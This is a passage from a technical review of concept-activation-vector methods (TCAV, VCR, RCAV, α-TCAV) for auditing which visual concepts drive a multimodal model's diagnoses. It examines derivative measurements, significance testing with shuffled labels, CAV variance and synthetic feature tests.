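Suppose the derivatives for three photographs are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.8. The TCAV score is 2/3, which suggests that the concept tends to raise the output. The average is −0.2, which suggests the opposite. Both summaries are correct, because the concept slightly favours "malignant" in two photographs and strongly disfavours it in the third. An auditor who sees only the average can't tell this case from one in which all three derivatives are −0.2. The TCAV score ignores the sizes of the derivatives, so it doesn't show that one effect is eight times as large in magnitude as each of the others.

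Kim and colleagues point out themselves that one could use the magnitudes too. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose a compromise. They note that a derivative of zero counts the same as a negative one in the TCAV score, and that the score jumps when a derivative crosses zero, which can make it unstable. They replace the yes/no count with a smooth function:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\big(\alpha\,\nabla S(\mathbf{a}_i)^{\top}\mathbf{v}\big),$$

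where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A derivative of zero now contributes 0.5, and larger ones contribute values closer to 0 or 1. For the three photographs, the result is 0.43 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.56 with $\alpha = 10$, and it approaches 0.67 as $\alpha$ grows. The choice of $\alpha$ can therefore decide on which side of neutral a concept falls. Schnoor and colleagues derive values for $\alpha$ from a statistical model of how CAVs vary. For an audit of a few top words, a histogram of the derivatives would show more than any of these numbers.

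### What the derivative measures at the final layer

After the final transformer block, where VCR usually reads its activations, only a normalisation and a multiplication by the output vocabulary matrix remain, so we can write the derivative out in full. Leaving out the normalisation at first, the log-probability of token $t$ is

$$\log p(t) = \mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{a} - \log\sum_{t'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{t'}^{\top}\mathbf{a}},$$

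where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the token's row in the vocabulary matrix, or its output direction. Differentiating along $\mathbf{v}$ gives

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\nabla\log p(t) = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{w}_t - \sum_{t'} p(t')\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{t'}.$$

The result is large if the concept direction aligns more with the output direction of "malignant" than it does, on average, with the output directions of the tokens the model gives high probability.

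The normalisation changes the details. A common form divides the activation by $r$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the activation scaled to length one, the derivative becomes

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbf{w}_t - \sum_{t'} p(t')\,\mathbf{w}_{t'}\Big)^{\top}\Gamma\,\big(\mathbf{v} - (\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\top}\mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}\big).$$

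The last bracket removes the part of the step that only changes the activation's length, since the normalisation would undo it. Another common form of normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes any part of the step that adds the same amount to every entry.

If the model used ink to arrive at "malignant", it did so before this point, because no later layers remain. A high score means only that the direction VCR fitted for "ink" resembles the direction that produces the word "malignant". The resemblance could come from the model's use of ink or from a correlation in the probe images.

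One case shows how close the measurement can come to plain correlation. With a very strong ridge penalty and centred data, the CAV points along $\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\mathbf{a}_i - \bar{\mathbf{a}})$, where $y_i$ is the concept label. Let $d_i$ be the logit of "malignant" minus the logit of "benign" for image $i$. If we ignore the normalisation and use this difference as the task score, the sensitivity is proportional to

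$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{mal}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{ben}})^{\top}\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\mathbf{a}_i - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(d_i - \bar{d}).$$

The right-hand side is $N$ times the covariance between the CLIP labels and the model's answers. An auditor could compute this covariance without activations or gradients, and it would fail in the same way in the hospital X-ray marker example. A weaker penalty lets the probe cancel other variation, so its result can differ from the covariance. In Janizek and colleagues' synthetic tests, VCR and a correlational method often disagreed, so those runs were probably not close to this limit.

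The final layer also has little to say about differences between images. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that if only a linear map (plus a constant) remains and the score is a logit, the derivative is $\mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{v}$ for every image. The TCAV score is then always 0 or 1. VCR's log-probability still depends on the image, but if only "malignant" and "benign" have noticeable probability, its gradient (again without the normalisation) is

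$$p(\text{benign})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{mal}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{ben}}).$$

The derivative has the same sign for every photograph, and photographs that the model already considers malignant count for little in the average.

Aslam and colleagues use their result to replace gradient computations at the last few layers with one inner product at the end. To test this shortcut, they measured the agreement between two layers as one minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores. With difference-in-means directions, agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the end of three image classifiers, but it fell to 0.20 in one case, at the layer just before the end of a DenseNet trained on faces. In the text classifier RoBERTa, agreement was 1.00 with differences in means but only 0.44 to 0.70 with support vector machines. VCR's probes are more similar to support vector machines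 than to differences in means, so its final-layer ranking may not hold for earlier layers.

### Answers with more than one token

At the final layer, the derivative also ignores most of a long answer. Positions in a decoder exchange information only through attention inside the layers. When the model predicts the second token of "malignant", it works at the position of the first token, and the attention there can read what the earlier layers computed at the last prompt token. It can't read the final block's output at that position, because no attention follows the final block. That output affects only the next token, so all other terms in the task score have a gradient of zero:

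$$\nabla S = \frac{1}{L}\,\nabla\log p(\text{first token}).$$

If a tokenizer splits "malignant" into "mal" and "ignant", VCR measures the response of "mal" and halves it. The halving affects all concepts equally, so it doesn't change their ranking for this answer. It is a more serious problem when two answers start with the same token. The derivatives for "type A" and "type B" are identical, so the measurement can't show which type the model prefers.

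Single-token answers avoid the problem. Taking the activation from an earlier layer, as Janizek and colleagues did in their experiment with fish and golf balls, also avoids it.

At an earlier layer, one must also choose which token positions to move. Moving only the last prompt token leaves out anything the other positions still contribute to the output. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compute a derivative for every token of a vision transformer. They multiply each derivative by the attention its token receives from the classification token, which the model uses to produce its answer, and then average the results. Up to a constant, this is the derivative for moving all tokens at once, each in proportion to the attention it receives. They chose this weighting because the derivatives became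 more uniform across tokens in deeper layers, while attention became more concentrated. They did not test it on images for which the right answer is known.

### When "malignant" and "benign" rise together

VCR's task score contains only one of the two possible answers. The model could also continue "The lesion is" with "a", "likely" or "located", and a step along a concept direction can shift probability from those words to both answers:

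| Next token | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| "malignant" | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "benign" | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The log-probability of "malignant" rises by 0.41, so the concept gets a positive score. But the log-probability of "benign" rises by the same amount, so "benign" is still 1.5 times as likely as "malignant". The step makes the model more likely to answer in the expected form but doesn't change its diagnosis.

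A difference of the two log-probabilities avoids this. For single-token answers, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

$$D = \log p(\text{malignant}) - \log p(\text{benign}) = z_{\text{mal}} - z_{\text{ben}}.$$

In the table, $D$ is −0.41 both before and after the step. VCR could use $D$ without extra computation, because one backward pass also gives its gradient. The auditor should still check that the two answers together have a substantial probability, since otherwise $D$ compares two words that the model is unlikely to write.

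Other researchers already use such scores. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, study how language models respond to reworded multiple-choice questions, and subtract the logit of the strongest wrong option from that of the correct one. Janizek and colleagues also compare two answers in part of their work. In their synthetic tests, they measure the true effect of a visual feature with

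$$\frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{positive}) + p(\text{negative})},$$

which depends only on the difference between the two logits. The VCR score in the same tests is the derivative for "positive" alone. The tests therefore compare two quantities that can move in opposite directions, which may make VCR look worse than it would with a matching score. For the skin photographs, they use the log-probability of "malignant" alone both in VCR and when they check the results with altered images, so a shift in the form of the answer could affect both.

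### What a derivative can miss

A derivative describes an extremely small step, whereas ink in a photograph changes the activation by a definite amount. For a step of size $\varepsilon$,

$$S(\mathbf{a} + \varepsilon\mathbf{v}) - S(\mathbf{a}) = \varepsilon\,\nabla S(\mathbf{a})^{\top}\mathbf{v} + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

and the remaining terms can outweigh the first one if the step is large.

Saturation is a simple case. Suppose only "malignant" and "benign" are plausible, and a photograph with ink has $D = 5$, so the probability of "malignant" is 0.993. If ink accounts for 6 units of $D$, removing it would lower $D$ to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the log-probability would fall by 1.31. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $D$ at $D = 5$ is only 0.0067, which predicts a fall of 6 × 0.0067 = 0.04. VCR would therefore underestimate the effect by a factor of more than 30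 on photographs like this, where ink decides the answer. Using $D$ as the score solves this problem, but if the activation comes from an earlier layer, the layers after it can saturate too.

Language models also appear to resist small changes to their activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), the researchers rotated activations in an early layer of six language models towards various directions and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. They kept the length of the activation constant:

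$$\mathbf{a}(\theta) = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{a} + \sin\theta\,\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_{\perp},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_{\perp}$ is the unit vector along the part of the direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}$. The response stayed small at first and rose after a certain angle. On such a plateau, a derivative can be close to zero for a concept that has a strong effect at a realistic size. The plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. VCR's usual layer has none in between, so the problem mainly affects auditors who move to earlier layers to avoid the difficulties of the final one.

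Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed directions for concepts such as gender or sentiment as differences in means, and found that the plateau was narrower along these directions than along mixtures of two of them. This suggests that a CAV that mixes concepts would seem less influential than a pure one, but the effect is small. With their fitted exponent of about 2.3, the activation has to move only about 5% further to leave the plateau along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions than along either one alone.

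Hu and colleagues tested how well a derivative predicts a real change. They took questions that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly and tried to predict which rewordings would make it fail. They used the gradient at a middle layer and the actual change in the activation there to estimate whether the correct answer would lose its lead. This estimate ranked a failure above a non-failure 68% of the time, compared with 87% for the size of the lead before the rewording, which uses no information about the rewording. In another experiment, a derivative correctly predicted in 73 of 82 cases whether an activation change taken from a second prompt would raise or lower the target answer's log-probability. They chose that analysis after seeing other results, so it is weaker evidence. Derivatives can be useful, but they may fail when the layer is far from the output or the change is large.

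The derivatives along the whole path do give the exact effect of a finite step:

$$S(\mathbf{a} + \varepsilon\mathbf{v}) - S(\mathbf{a}) = \int_0^{\varepsilon}\nabla S(\mathbf{a} + \tau\mathbf{v})^{\top}\mathbf{v}\;d\tau.$$

Hu and colleagues approximated this integral numerically and found that it described the effect of changing an activation better than a single gradient did. A larger gap remained between that effect and the effect of rewording the question, because the activations at other positions still came from the original wording. Editing a photograph would likewise change many activations at once. And if the CAV doesn't match the way activations move when ink appears, even the exact integral measures the effect of moving to an activation that no real photograph produces.

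### Taking a step of finite size

A simple alternative is to take the step and look at the output. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, did this for image classifiers. Their method, RCAV, measures the change in a class's probability after a step of size $\alpha$:

$$s(\mathbf{a}) = p(\mathbf{a} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) - p(\mathbf{a}).$$

For a whole class, they compute the share of images for which $s$ is at least zero and subtract 0.5.

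To check the scores of individual images, they built two datasets in which they could change a concept and measure its true effect. In the first, of lymph node tissue, they raised the contrast of the cancerous samples so that a network could learn contrast as a shortcut. They measured the true effect as the change in the prediction when they altered an image's contrast by 3%. In the second, of clothing, they gave all T-shirts a spiral texture and all other shirts a zigzag texture, then blended the textures in the test images.

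Pfau and colleagues measured how often each method correctly ordered two images by sensitivity, where guessing gives 50%. RCAV was right for 92% of the tissue pairs and 64% of the clothing pairs. The derivative used in TCAV was right for 45% and 53%, respectively. They conclude that the derivative fails even for small changes.

Their own results with different step sizes, from the same layer for the tissue images, cast doubt on that explanation:

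| Step size | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

The average change grows in proportion to the step size from 0.1 to 10, as it would if a derivative described it well. With a step of 0.1, RCAV is nearly computing a derivative and still gets 81% of pairs right, so most of its advantage over TCAV's 45% must come from something other than step size. The most likely source is the choice of output. RCAV and the true effect both use the probability, which hardly moves when the network is very confident, while TCAV differentiates the logit. Pfau and colleagues also describe TCAV's score as a cosine similarity, which would discard the length of the gradient. At other layers, TCAV got 68% to 70% of pairs right, still below RCAV's 83% to 91%. In an audit, differentiating the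 output of interest matters at least as much as taking larger steps.

A finite step also can't help if no single direction represents the concept. Pfau and colleagues compared the activations of each test image before and after the change and looked for the one direction that best reproduces all the differences. By their measure, that direction reproduced 37% to 84% of the differences for contrast, depending on the layer, but only 24% to 44% for textures. This may explain the weaker result for clothing.

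### Newer tests and the size of the step

The main practical question is how far to move the activations along the CAV. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models through their activations, recommends trying a range of step sizes, because the response is close to linear only for small ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a test at "natural scale", meaning a step as large as the activation change between matched inputs. For VCR, a natural choice would be the standard deviation of the photographs' activations along the CAV.

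Derivatives still require much less computation for a first search. One backward pass per image gives the derivatives for every word, whereas a finite step in an earlier layer requires a separate run through the remaining layers for each image and word. With 328 photographs and 20,000 words, testing one step size takes 6.56 million runs, compared with 16,400 for the top 50 words. At the final block, finite steps require little computation even for all words, since only the normalisation and the output matrix have to run again.

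The colour swaps of Savietto and colleagues and the steering experiments of Deng and colleagues are also finite-step tests, applied to LMMs. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) instead reports, for small LMMs, the smallest step along a concept direction, such as from "facing left" to "facing right", that changes the meaning of the model's description of a scene. This method detects effects beyond a plateau, but someone has to judge when the meaning has changed.

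The most developed successor to the TCAV procedure is for text. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, test whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race. They first remove the part of the activation that already lies along the concept direction, then add the concept back in a controlled amount:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \rho\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} + \lambda\mathbf{v}.$$

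Here $\rho$ is the activation's position along the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, relative to neutral texts. They scale $\mathbf{v}$ so that $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 covers the concept's range in the model on ordinary texts. They run the model at 11 values of $\lambda$, fit a straight line to the outputs and use its slope as the sensitivity. The slope can miss a curved response. For example, if the probability of an answer is 0.6 at both ends of the range and 0.4 in the middle, the slope is zero even though the answer depends on the concept.

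Their results show that the outcome of such a test still depends on which direction is used. One task asked models whether to convict a defendant based on a short quotation. With Saul-7B, a legal language model, the conviction rate was 2.9 percentage points higher for quotations in African American Language than for mainstream English versions. Steering with a race vector fitted to dialect texts gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points with the same sign. A vector fitted to another dataset at a different layer gave 4.6 points. When Cyberey and colleagues instead stated the defendant's race in the prompt, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants. In the other three models, the two vectors gave much more similar sensitivities for conviction, but these too had the opposite sign to the effect of stating the race.

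## Telling real sensitivity from chance

Every word on VCR's list gets a score, including words that have nothing to do with skin, because ridge regression returns a direction for any column of labels, even random numbers, and the derivative of the output along a direction is almost never exactly zero. If an auditor drew 20,000 random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, a typical one would have a cosine of about 0.02 with the average gradient, but the largest cosine would be about 0.09. The top-ranked directions would therefore look important even though they were random. To interpret the score for "ink", the auditor needs to know how large a score chance alone can produce.

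### The original TCAV test

Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times, to tell real sensitivity from chance. Each time, they kept the same concept pictures, drew a new batch of random pictures, fitted a new CAV and computed a new TCAV score (the share of images with a positive derivative). They then used a t-test to compare the average score with 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent influence.

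Nicolson and colleagues describe a version of the test that uses random CAVs, which separate one set of random images from another, as a control. They compare the average TCAV scores of the concept CAVs and the random CAVs, and consider the concept meaningful if the difference has a p-value below 0.01.

Both versions of the test compare average scores, so a direction can pass merely because it is stable across fits. Aslam and colleagues proved that the TCAV score of a logit is always 0 or 1 if only a linear map follows the layer. Random CAVs then score 0 or 1 about equally often. Suppose a concept's CAV hardly changes between fits and scores 1 in all 30 runs. Comparing these scores with those of 30 random CAVs gives a t-value of about 5.4, which is highly significant, even though about half of the random CAVs also scored 1.

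Pfau and colleagues checked TCAV for false positives on the image classifier GoogLeNet. They paired colours with the class "apron" and textures with "great white shark" because these concepts and classes seemed unrelated. TCAV with its t-test found a significant influence at every layer they tested.

They recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the concept labels among the images, fits a CAV to the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times (they used 500) to measure how often a meaningless CAV scores at least as high as the real one. With this test, their finite-step method RCAV had a false positive rate of 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and 0% for both after a correction for multiple tests. The choice of test accounts for much of the improvement. For sharks, before correction, the false positive rate was 93% for RCAV with a t-test and 60% for TCAV with a permutation test.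 Nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these false positives may reflect real sensitivity.

### VCR's test and the number of runs

VCR resamples the probe images with replacement, repeats the procedure on each resample, and uses a t-test to compare each word's scores with zero. Because it tests many words, it divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction). For 20,000 words, the p-value has to be below 0.0000025. For the chest radiographs, Janizek and colleagues randomly split 400 images in half 25 times.

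If a word's scores over $B$ runs have the average $\bar\psi$ and the standard deviation $s$, then

$$t = \frac{\bar\psi}{s/\sqrt{B}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{B}$ is correct for independent measurements, but these runs reuse the same images. Two random halves of the 400 radiographs share about 100 of their 200 images. Extra runs give a more precise average over all possible resamples of these images, but no information about other patients.

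Suppose a word has an average score of 0.2 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2 between runs. With 25 runs, $t$ is 0.2 / (0.2/5) = 5. With 100 runs, $t$ is 10, even though the photographs, model and word are the same. The p-value falls from about 0.00004, which is too high to be significant when testing 20,000 words, to about $10^{-16}$.

Janizek and colleagues say resampling is meant to ensure that a word's scores have the same direction across resamples. The t-test doesn't check this. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, about 16 of the 100 runs have a negative score, yet the word easily passes the t-test.

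A word with meaningless labels can pass too. Imagine that someone assigns each photograph a random number and treats these numbers as the labels for a word. The resulting score won't be exactly zero, and because each photograph keeps its number in every resample, the runs will scatter around that score instead of around zero. If this scatter is as large as the chance variation of the score itself, which is what resampling is meant to imitate, we can calculate how often such words pass:

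| Runs | $t$ in the example | Smallest average that passes | Meaningless words that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.23 times the spread | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.50 times the spread | 62% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.24 times the spread | 81% |

These figures include the correction for 20,000 words. The correction lowers the threshold by a fixed factor, but the p-value keeps falling as the auditor adds runs. With 25 runs, about 4,800 of 20,000 meaningless words would still pass.

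The words that Janizek and colleagues present are less affected by this problem than the table suggests. For the chest radiographs, they chose the 20 significant words with the highest average scores and the 20 with the lowest, so a word also needed a high or low score to appear. But calling these words "statistically significant" adds little to the evidence for them.

A simple fix is to use the spread between runs directly, without dividing it by $\sqrt{B}$. In the example, about 95% of the runs lie between −0.19 and 0.59. This interval includes zero, and adding runs barely changes its width. To account for testing 20,000 words, the auditor could require the average to be at least 4.7 times the spread, assuming normally distributed scores. The interval is only approximate, because a resample drawn with replacement contains on average 63% of the distinct images. CAVs fitted to it are probably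 noisier than the CAV for the full set, which would make the interval too wide.

### Shuffled labels

A corrected interval can show that a score reliably differs from zero, but not that it is larger than the score of a meaningless direction. An auditor can test this by shuffling the labels, as Pfau and colleagues did. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) describes similar controls for ridge probes on graded scores, the kind of probe VCR uses. In that study, the researchers repeated the entire fit with shuffled scores to check whether the probes predicted better than chance. They also removed the fitted direction from the activations and compared the effect with that of removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled scores.

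In VCR, shuffling changes only the labels, so the auditor can reuse the stored activations and gradients and repeat just the quick fits without running the LMM again.

If $r$ of $R$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(r+1)/(R+1)$, the formula used in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026). It is at least $1/(R+1)$, so reaching VCR's threshold for 20,000 words takes about 400,000 shuffles. That is feasible for VCR, but the method in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) needs less computation. It compares the largest observed value with a distribution of largest values under shuffled labels. For VCR, the auditor would apply the same shuffle to every column, record the largest score among all 20,000 words, and repeat this 1,000 times. A word passes at the 5% level if its score exceeds 95% of these maxima. This takes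 about 13 trillion multiplications, or a few seconds on the graphics card that Janizek and colleagues used. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for near-synonyms, because words with similar labels still have similar labels after the shuffle.

Vectors drawn at random from the whole activation space are a weaker control. VCR's directions all lie in the span of the photographs' activations, which has at most 328 dimensions, while a random vector in 2,000 dimensions has only about 16% of its squared length in that span. If the average gradient lies in the span and directions fitted to noise are spread evenly over it, those directions will typically score about 2.5 times as high as fully random vectors. In the shark test, RCAV's false positive rate before correction was 40% when random vectors were the comparison and 13% when shuffled labels were.

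Training CAVs on shuffled labels would also reveal any error from fitting them without an intercept. Without one, all CAVs would share a component, and the derivative along it could make the scores of thousands of words differ reliably from zero. Shuffling doesn't change the average of the labels, so the CAVs trained on shuffled labels would contain the same component and their scores would shift too.

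### Random words and models with nothing to find

Shuffling breaks every connection between a word and the images, but real words that are irrelevant to skin still have such connections. For example, the CLIP scores for "parliament" may vary with a photograph's lighting or framing, and the LMM may respond to either. The word would then correctly pass the shuffle test because its direction affects the output, even though the output doesn't depend on the concept of a parliament.

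An auditor can therefore also compare "ink" with a random selection of words from the list. If 30% of arbitrary nouns pass the significance test, passing it is weak evidence that any particular word matters. The auditor should compare the size of the scores and check how far the score for "ink" stands out from those for words nobody would expect to matter.

Another option is to run the same test on a model with random weights, which has learned no concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probing and other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing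 findings against explicit alternative hypotheses, as well as measuring how much they vary with the sample. VCR's resampling only measures this variation.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked for chance effects using classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. In one of these, the largest TCAV effect was 0.83 times the typical largest effect in classifiers trained on the real diagnoses, above the limit of 0.25 they had set in advance. The choice of layer explains part of this failure, because in two of the three network types they measured TCAV at the last layers, where the score is always 0 or 1.

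Rahman and colleagues' own method uses a diffusion model to generate skin images in which a concept such as pigmentation gradually increases. They tested it on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, and a significance test on the individual classifiers found a positive effect in 13% of cases. They attribute this to the test treating the generated image sequences as independent evidence when the relevant unit was the model. VCR's t-test makes a similar mistake with its runs. Comparing effect sizes was more informative. Relative to the normal variation in each classifier's output, pigmentation had an average effect of 1.01 in six classifiers trained on real diagnoses and 0.23 in the 18 trained on shuffled ones. The real average was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled group, which was 0.88, but by much less than a tiny p-value would suggest.

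Retraining a whole LMM on shuffled answers would take a lot of compute. As a rough substitute, an auditor could repeat the ranking with an answer unrelated to malignancy. If "tattoo" scores just as high for that answer, its score for "malignant" probably reflects a general response to photographs showing tattoos.

### How CAVs vary with the number of images

The spread between fits depends on how many images go into each one. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of all its entries. They prove for several kinds of classifier that this total falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Ten times as many random images therefore reduce the variance to about a tenth. For a single image with gradient $\mathbf{g}$, the variance of the derivative is

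$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{g}^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{g},$$

so it falls at the same rate.

They confirmed this for image, text and tabular models, and for the vision layers of CLIP and the LMM LLaVA-1.5, using 10 to 300 random examples per fit. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference in means gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computing time.

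The proof treats the concept images as fixed. If these are also a sample, they add an error of their own. For $n_1$ images without the concept and $n_2$ with it, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the difference in means as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2},$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of the activations in the two groups. With 30 hand-picked pictures of stripes, the second term remains however many random pictures the user adds.

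In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score, unlike that of the derivatives, stopped falling even though the CAVs kept getting more stable. They suspect that images with a derivative close to zero are responsible, because a slight change in the CAV can flip the derivative's sign.

### Why votes near zero stay unstable

Schnoor and colleagues analyse this with a simple model. For a given image, they assume that the measured derivative follows a normal distribution around its true value $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that the image counts as positive is then

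$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\mu$ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If $\mu$ is zero, it stays at 1/2 for any $N$, and the variance of the vote stays at 1/4, the maximum for a quantity between 0 and 1. Averaging over many images doesn't necessarily reduce the variance, because all of them use the same CAV and their votes can flip together.

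The usual remedy, Multi-TCAV, divides the images into $s$ batches, fits a CAV to each and averages the $s$ TCAV scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stable scores, since the variance falls as $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues object that each CAV is then fitted to only a fraction of the images, which pulls the result towards 0.5. For example, if a single CAV fitted to all the images gives an expected vote of 0.84, splitting them into five batches lowers it to 0.67.

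α-TCAV, their smoothed TCAV score, instead fits one CAV to all the images and gives each image a graded vote. To set the amount of smoothing, it first divides each image's derivative $S_i$ by its own standard error $\tau_i$, computed from the covariance of the CAV. The score for $m$ images is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the measurement and no prior preference for any value. The earlier photographs had derivatives of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.8. If each derivative has a standard error of 0.2, the votes are 0.69, 0.69 and almost 0, and the score is 0.46 instead of TCAV's 0.67. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV with $s$ batches, and under the paper's model its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept, the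 variance is about a third lower.

Graded votes reduce the instability but don't eliminate it. If the true derivative is zero, $S_i/\tau_i$ follows a standard normal distribution no matter how many images are used to compute the CAV. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12 rather than 1/4, but adding images doesn't reduce it further.

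Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and three versions of a classifier. For each setting, they fitted 250 CAVs from new samples of 40, 160 or 400 images. Scores from standard TCAV varied most, and those from α-TCAV matched to Multi-TCAV varied least. The concept rankings hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affected how certain the scores appeared.

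The results also depended on which images defined the true direction. A direction found by comparing all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it could partly reflect which species have the attribute. Comparing birds within each species sometimes gave quite different results. When scores were measured against these within-species directions, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly with more images, because the CAVs were converging on a different direction.

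### What carries over to VCR

VCR averages the derivatives themselves, so a small change in a CAV changes the score only slightly, and a derivative close to zero contributes almost nothing. VCR's scores therefore don't have the variance plateau seen in TCAV scores, and they don't need Multi-TCAV or graded votes to stabilise them. The problem returns only when an auditor reduces a score to its sign, for example by listing which words raise or lower the probability of "malignant".

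The $1/N$ rule is more relevant, but it may not hold exactly. The proof applies as the number of images becomes very large, whereas VCR fits about 2,000 weights to 328 photographs. With a fixed $\lambda$, adding photographs also weakens the ridge penalty relative to the data, which can shift the direction itself.

Dividing a score by its standard error works for VCR too. In the example with an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.2, the ratio is 1, so the true sensitivity has an 84% probability of being positive under Schnoor and colleagues' model. This probability is the same with 25 runs as with 100, so the auditor needs more photographs to become more certain. If the $1/N$ rule holds, four times as many photographs would halve the spread, and the same average score would then give a probability of 98%.

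## Tests on synthetic images where the right answer is known

A score can pass every significance test and still misrepresent what the model uses, for example because the CAV points the wrong way. Nobody knows the right answer for real photographs, so Janizek and colleagues drew simple images, trained LMMs to depend on chosen features to different degrees, and compared VCR's scores with the features' measured effects on the output. The synthetic images of Nicolson and colleagues inspired the design.

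### Eight pairs of features

| Pair | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Red / green | Coloured rectangles, with small ellipses as distractors |
| Left / right | An ellipse in the left or right half |
| Top / bottom | An ellipse in the upper or lower half |
| One / many | One large ellipse or 6 to 10 small ones |
| Horizontal / vertical | A bar lying flat or standing upright |
| Square / circle | An outlined square or circle of the same width |
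| Empty / filled | A hollow or solid ellipse |
| Striped / solid | A rectangle with vertical stripes or a uniform fill |

The images are 224 × 224 pixels with a plain grey background. The program that draws them switches each feature on or off separately, so an image can have both features of a pair, one, or neither.

The training set for each pair had 400 images, half labelled "positive" and half "negative". Janizek and colleagues set the first feature's correlation with the positive label to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave the second feature the opposite value. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B to complete the phrase "This image is" with the right label, training only the last transformer block for five passes through the data. They trained ten models for each condition, each on a resampled training set, for a total of 400 models.

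They measured each feature's true effect on 200 new images, 50 for each combination of the two features. The effect of feature $X$ is a difference in average probability:

$$\Delta_X = \mathbb{E}[P(\text{positive}) \mid X \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[P(\text{positive}) \mid X \text{ absent}].$$

Suppose the average probability of "positive" is 0.9 for images with only red, 0.6 with both colours, 0.5 with neither and 0.2 with only green. The effect of red is then (0.9 + 0.6)/2 − (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.40, and the effect of green is −0.30. Green appears equally often with and without red, so it can't distort the result for red.

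### A formula that doesn't give zero

The appendix gives the number of training images that contain a feature with nominal correlation $\rho$ as

$$n_{\text{pos}} = \frac{N_{\text{pos}}}{2}(\rho + 1), \qquad n_{\text{neg}} = \frac{N_{\text{neg}}}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{\rho + 1}{2}\Big).$$

These numbers don't produce the intended correlations:

| Nominal correlation | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
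| Share of positive images with the feature | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of negative images with the feature | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Actual correlation | −0.58 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1 |

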